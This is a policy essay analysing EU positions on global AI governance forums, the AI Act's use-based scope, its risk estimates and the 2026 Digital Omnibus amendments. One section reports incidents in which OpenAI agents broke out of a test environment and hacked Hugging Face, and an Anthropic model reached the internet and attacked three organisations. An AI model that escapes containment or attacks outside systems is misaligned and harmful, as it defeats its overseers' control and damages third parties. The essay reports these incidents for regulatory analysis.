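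His argument also follows from the EU's second reason for taking part. If officials must check every declaration against EU law, each new forum adds another text to check and another meeting to attend. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta made a similar complaint, telling the same panel that principles and codes had proliferated and that it was time to connect them. In a debate reported in the European Internet Forum's *AI multilateral discussions*, Axel Voss described the G7, the OECD and the EU as working in their "own bubbles".

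Two meetings in Geneva illustrate the overlap. Two weeks after Heikkilä spoke, the ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" there, which ministers attended (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). A year later the UN opened its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same city.

But the forums differ in who can attend, so merging them can leave countries out. The OECD's Lucia Russo told the panel that only six of the merged Global Partnership's 44 members were outside the OECD. Most African and Asian governments do not belong to the OECD, so moving a discussion there can exclude them.

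Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry said that a few companies in a few countries held the real power in AI, and he wanted the Global South at the "decision-making tables", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). He asked for affordable computing power, training data from more parts of the world, and help for regulators who lack the means to test a system. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* welcomed the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to chair the UN dialogue as a move away from the "usual clique of Western nations".

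Heikkilä did not oppose a UN forum, and he expected the merged partnership to reach more countries over time. His disagreement with Singh was mostly about emphasis. He worried about repetition between forums, which is a problem for those already invited to all of them.

### New Delhi and Geneva in 2026

Heikkilä seems to have made no published remarks on these questions in 2026, but two large meetings that year tested his argument.

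The first was India's AI Impact Summit in February, which about 300,000 people attended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described it as more of a trade show than a policy conference, and said it marked the summits' turn from safety towards spreading the technology. The United States, China, the EU, all the G7 countries and dozens of others endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks. Even so, the head of the American delegation told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

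Virkkunen endorsed the declaration for the EU, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). The AI Office also planned two panels, one to present the code of practice for general-purpose models. CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit* listed Virkkunen and Sioli as participants, but not Heikkilä. Judged by Heikkilä's two reasons, the declaration was safe for the EU but did little to promote EU rules, because it was not binding.

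The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to IISD, a policy institute, the ITU's AI for Good summit and the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, a long-standing UN meeting on digital development, took place the same week. This was the timing Heikkilä had wanted, though the Compact had already called for it. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

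Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, spoke for the EU. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he particularly stressed the new scientific panel, which Heikkilä had called "quite a crucial component" of the Compact a year earlier. He said the panel mattered because political debate on AI had moved faster than the evidence, and he insisted that the panel be free of outside pressure.

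The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its preliminary report found that the United States accounts for about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15%. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents were developing more slowly. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise the evidence.

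Part of the report supported Heikkilä's complaint. The panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide and found governance fragmented and largely voluntary, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Yet the panel's own report covered many of the same risks as the International AI Safety Report, another large expert review, which Bengio had presented in New Delhi five months before. The UN report's one clear advantage is that governments outside the West will find it harder to dismiss as somebody else's.

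The Dialogue also produced information that a smaller forum would probably have missed. A consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At a meeting of policy experts later that month, several participants called the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent only working-level officials to the Dialogue, and the UN has so far mandated just one more session, in New York in May 2027.

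Heikkilä hoped for fewer forums, but new ones have kept appearing. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group concerned with supply chains for chips and AI. The EU joined in June 2026, which gave it another forum to attend. In July the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 heads of state, company executives and UN officials, met for the first time, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project. The G7 left the Hiroshima Process out of its leaders' texts that summer, although it had updated the reporting framework for companies in May.

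Heikkilä treated the growing number of forums mainly as an organisational problem that mergers and better scheduling could solve. That view fits the Global Partnership and the OECD, whose members largely wanted the same things. However, much of the recent growth comes from groups that the United States and China set up to gain influence, and his view does not fit those.

The Geneva meeting produced a different remedy, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives without merging them. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk classes and common ways to report incidents. Chatham House thinks this could help countries outside the great-power rivalry, but says it could not bind the United States or China and might add to the fragmentation if handled badly. This approach is closer to Claybaugh's request to connect the frameworks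 than to Heikkilä's wish for fewer of them.

### Common ground on risk, and the comparison with the internet

Heikkilä told the 2025 panel that, despite the near-chaos, the various initiatives pointed in the same direction. His main example was the risk-based approach, which sets stricter requirements where AI can do more harm. He found it in the AI Act, the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct, and some of the summit statements.

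The Council of Europe's convention supports his claim, since it scales states' measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. But the same phrase covers very different obligations. The AI Act is binding, while the Hiroshima code is voluntary and companies report on their own conduct. Twenty had done so by April 2025, and Yoichi Iida, the former Japanese official who moderated the panel, called the reports "a little bit difficult to read". The texts also sort risks differently. The AI Act does so mainly by what a system is used for, while the Hiroshima code is addressed to developers of the most advanced systems. Costa Rica's request a year later for comparable risk classes suggests that governments had not agreed on how to classify risk. Heikkilä had identified a shared starting point, and he said that more convergence was desirable.

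He was more sceptical about borrowing from internet governance. An audience member asked how governing AI differed from governing the internet in its early years. Heikkilä disagreed with a claim he had heard two days earlier, that internet governance would suit AI because AI was on the internet. He said that robots and self-driving cars contain AI that is not on the internet, and that AI raises many issues with no counterpart in internet governance. He thought AI governance could take "some inspiration" from the older field but not much more. Ansgar Koene of EY added that the risk of AI depends on how it is used, while the internet is more uniform.

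Singh agreed that AI was the broader subject, but wanted to keep the internet model's practice of involving the people who build and use a technology as well as governments. Later events have supported his view on procedure. The UN opened its 2026 Dialogue to companies, researchers and civil society, and in its statement there the EU called their participation "a key principle" of international AI governance. Heikkilä's objection holds for the content of the rules, since experience with domain names helps little in deciding how to test a surgical robot.

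## Their public case for the AI Act and the objections to it

On the same panel in June 2025, Heikkilä also defended the AI Act itself, saying that it regulates uses of AI rather than the technology, leaves at least 80% of AI systems alone, and prevents a patchwork of national laws in the EU. A year earlier he had argued that people must trust AI before they will use it, and in July 2025 he added that the EU could update the Act without rewriting it. In 2021, Gross had already made the arguments about national laws and the share of AI left alone.

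### Uses and technology

Most of the Act fits Heikkilä's description. In *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Bird & Bird counts 30 articles on high-risk systems and six on general-purpose AI. The high-risk rules depend mainly on what a system is used for.

The six articles on general-purpose AI are the problem for his claim, because they apply however a model is used. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the extra duties for the most advanced models begin with the model's "large pre-training run". Those duties therefore begin before anyone can use the model.

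A defender of Heikkilä could answer that the rules on models exist to make the rules on uses workable. According to the Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers must pass information to the companies that build products on their models. A firm that sells a recruitment tool, for example, needs that information to meet its own obligations. This explains the duty to share information, but not the duty to guard against loss of control or against models helping with biological weapons, which are dangers of the model itself.

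Heikkilä's description was accurate for the 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models. By June 2025 the Act included such rules, and they were five weeks from taking effect. He knew about them, since he discussed the code of practice for these models in Geneva two weeks later. He was probably repeating an outdated line from earlier talks.

The boundary has also become less clear in the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, describes a dispute over one paragraph of the draft, under which a general-purpose system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely exclude high-risk uses. Large providers object that this would cover almost every general model merely because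 it could do a high-risk task.

Dantas, who sits on the Act's Advisory Forum for a Portuguese technology cooperative, replies that providers can exclude such uses if they want to, because they already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. The comparison is limited, because a request for a bomb recipe is fairly easy to recognise, while ranking job applicants looks like ordinary office work. If the paragraph stays in, a system could count as high-risk before anyone has used it for a high-risk purpose.

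### Escaped agents and the research exemption

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 cast more doubt on the idea that the Act regulates only uses. OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

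The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product goes on the market. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that term for temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and the authorities' prior approval, so it hardly describes an escape.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official also told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed both remarks. The official's position is narrower than the Commission's statement to Soares that the duties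 cover a model's whole life from pre-training onwards. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market.

Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural, but the Commission has the stronger practical argument, since an agent that hacks a company does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. The Commission's case also depends on treating the model itself as regulated, because nobody had chosen to use these agents for any purpose on the Act's list. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies.

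### The share of AI that the Act leaves alone

Gross and Heikkilä used almost the same figure for different claims. Gross said that 80 to 85% of AI did not need "significant regulation". Heikkilä said that 80%, perhaps 85%, of AI systems "would be unaffected", and called this "our estimate". A chatbot whose only duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine is affected but not significantly regulated, so it would count towards Gross's figure but not Heikkilä's.

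The closest published basis for their figure is the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, the official study of the proposal's likely effects. According to *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, the assessment put the high-risk share at 5 to 15% of all AI applications. That would leave 85 to 95% outside the high-risk rules, so the figure both men gave was more cautious. They may also have subtracted systems with transparency duties, but neither explained the number.

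The estimate drew objections early on. Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, called the definition of high-risk systems expansive and asked for a substitute assessment by Parliament's own experts. Another critic, the Center for Data Innovation, which had hosted Gross's panel in 2021, overstated the proposal's scope by treating about €3.4 trillion of economic activity as high-risk. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, pointed out that this figure counted whole sectors, while the proposal covered only specific applications within them. In education, for example, the proposal covered only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

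Independent counts of high-risk systems have come out higher than the Commission's. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) examined 106 systems used in companies and found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk. It could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The share falling outside the high-risk rules would be 82% if all the unclassified systems were low-risk, which is within the range that Gross and Heikkilä gave, and 42% if all of them were high-risk.

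So the figure depends heavily on how lawyers classify the unclear cases. The same product may or may not be high-risk depending on where a customer installs it and what decisions it feeds into, and company websites rarely give that much detail. The 2023 study also used draft versions of the law. The final Act has a filter to exclude systems that work in a high-risk area but do only narrow or procedural tasks, which should lower the share. According to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the data came mainly from industry and were weighted towards Germany and the EU.

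The institute's newer study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covers 628 German start-ups and the final text of the Act. The institute could not classify 69 of the companies. Of the remaining 559, it classified 25.4% as high-risk, 26.3% as subject to transparency duties and 48.3% as low-risk. Even if all 69 unclear companies were low-risk, only 54% of the start-ups would be unaffected.

This is the best evidence against Heikkilä's number, though it counts companies rather than systems. The institute used a language model and human reviewers to sort 2,451 uses of AI, then classed each company by its riskiest use. A start-up with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk, so the share of companies is probably higher than the share of systems. Start-ups' products are also not typical of all AI, much of which runs unnoticed inside ordinary software.

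Gross's version can still be defended despite these findings, since most AI may well fall outside the heavier rules. Heikkilä's is harder to defend because transparency duties now apply to so many products. Among 111 start-ups working with generative AI, which produces text or images, 59% had transparency duties. The Commission made its estimate before ChatGPT, when users could converse with far fewer products.

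A high-risk classification is expensive for a small company. Studies for the impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost a firm of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year.

### Trust, uptake and benefits

Heikkilä told an ITU event in 2024 that trust was "the sine qua non for uptake", and that benefits depended on uptake. At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, he said that legislation had been necessary to establish trust, according to Acosta in *Governing advanced AI in practice*. Viola repeated the argument at the UN in July 2026, saying in the European Union's statement that there would be "no adoption without trust in the technology".

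The argument is that the law makes people trust AI, people who trust AI use it, and using it brings benefits. Heikkilä's term "sine qua non" makes the claim stronger than it needs to be, because it means the result cannot happen at all without the condition.

There is little evidence yet that the law creates trust, the benefit Heikkilä put at the centre of his case. The high-risk requirements have not started to apply, so nobody can compare public trust before and after. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre conceded in 2026 that "only implementation" could show whether the rules produce the intended outcomes, as quoted in King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). According to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, the cost study behind the impact assessment calculated only the cost of compliance and left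 out any effect on consumers' trust.

Interviews give some support to both sides. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Some participants welcomed the Act as a reliable, trustworthy standard and saw compliance as a competitive advantage. But interviewees also described companies avoiding high-risk products, longer development times and sceptical investors. A law can make customers more willing to buy AI while making companies less willing to build it, and the sample is too small to show which effect is larger. The appliedAI Institute found no difference in private funding between high-risk and other start-ups, which suggests that investors were not yet worried about the Act or had not yet looked into it.

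Trust plausibly tends to increase the uptake of AI. A hospital that distrusts a diagnostic system, for example, will be slow to buy it. But uptake does not strictly require trust, because people also use tools that their employer has chosen for them. The Joint Research Centre itself warned that hype could drive premature adoption and that public administrations might feel pressure to adopt AI quickly. The Commission's 2020 consultation found widespread worry about AI, but this does not prove that people use it less.

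Almost by definition, AI has to be used to bring benefits, but use does not guarantee them. Viola's speech listed harms that also grow with use, including the manipulation of children and rising demand for energy and water. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on what people do with AI, so this part of the argument is a better reason to regulate particular uses than to want more uptake in general.

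Udbhav Tiwari of Signal, another speaker on the Geneva panel, said that companies had been publishing less detail about their models over the past several years. Heikkilä's argument does not address this problem. If Tiwari is right, people have less to base their trust on, and a law can help only if it reverses the trend.

### One law for 27 countries

Heikkilä suggested at the Internet Governance Forum that without the AI Act, EU countries would have regulated AI themselves, leaving companies with a patchwork of national rules. Nobody can check what the 27 governments would have done, but companies seem to find the argument convincing. Participants in interviews by Hacker and colleagues said that having EU-wide rules instead of national ones was a reason to welcome the Act.

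Countries can still apply the same law differently, because national authorities supervise most AI systems and many governments were slow to appoint them. Heikkilä told the ITU event in 2024 that a decentralised system of national bodies would check high-risk systems before they reached the market. By late 2025, the appointments were behind schedule. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) announced its new AI Office on 30 July, three days before another group of the Act's rules took effect.

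Companies also complained to Hacker and colleagues about conflicting definitions and duplicate reports under the EU's own laws. For instance, a maker of medical devices must follow both the AI Act and the rules for its industry. The Act may have prevented a patchwork of national AI laws, but it added to the overlap among EU laws.

In Geneva, Heikkilä also said that the EU could update the high-risk areas without fully revising the law. It can do this for the list of specific uses, but not for the areas themselves. He praised the code of practice for general-purpose models as adaptable. Neither the updates nor the code could help with late standards. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the same panel that AI needed standards as rigorous as those of ISO, the international standards organisation, "but in a much shorter timeline". Four months later, the Commission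 proposed to amend the Act.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission blamed delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that check products, along with a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools. It later missed its legal deadline of February 2026 for guidance on classifying high-risk systems, and published only a draft in May.

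Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. The summary of the main changes below draws on that article, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

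| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Linked to the availability of standards and other support | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems inside products |
| Banned uses | No new ban among the main measures | Two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Supervision | AI Office to oversee many systems built on general-purpose models or inside very large platforms | Larger enforcement role for the AI Office |
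| Sensitive personal data | Companies may process it to find and correct bias, with safeguards | Wider legal basis for some of this processing |
| Company size | Relief for small firms extended to somewhat larger ones | Lighter requirements for certain categories of business |

The standalone systems got 16 more months, and the systems inside products got 12. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, notes that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force and raised the number of bans from eight to ten. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the risk-based approach as unchanged.

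Heikkilä's claim about updates is therefore correct but less useful than it sounded. The EU can add a high-risk use without a new law, but it needed one to deal with the first serious problem in applying the Act. That took eight months, which is quick for EU legislation. The AI Office's larger role supports his case for uniform rules, because one supervisor in Brussels replaces several national ones for the systems concerned. The Commission estimated that its new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

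Industry mostly wanted the delay. The appliedAI Institute recommended postponing both the high-risk and the transparency duties so that companies could prepare, and the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed asked for clearer guidance and less duplicate documentation. The Commission expected its proposal to save businesses and authorities roughly €300–430 million. King & Spalding, a law firm writing for non-EU companies, was harsher and called the Act "legislating by hypothesis". That objection would apply to any new law, since nobody can observe a law's effects before it applies. The firm made a stronger point when it noted that the Commission had needed an extension because its own preparations were late.

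Civil society groups feared that simplification would become an excuse to weaken the law. In the interviews by Hacker and colleagues, they opposed reopening the Act and wanted loopholes closed, especially on biometric surveillance. The Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain information about high-risk systems. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) warned that the proposed changes could let market authorities delay or refuse these bodies' requests. It also urged governments to reject any broad dismantling of rights protections.

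The Commission argued that its proposal would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. But someone rejected by a biased recruitment system in 2027 will not have the protection planned under the original timetable. The best argument for the delay is that, without standards or working authorities, the requirements would have protected that person poorly anyway.

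Parliament and the Council replaced the link to standards with fixed dates, so companies now know when the rules begin. They took a risk, because if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to apply the rules without them or change the law again.
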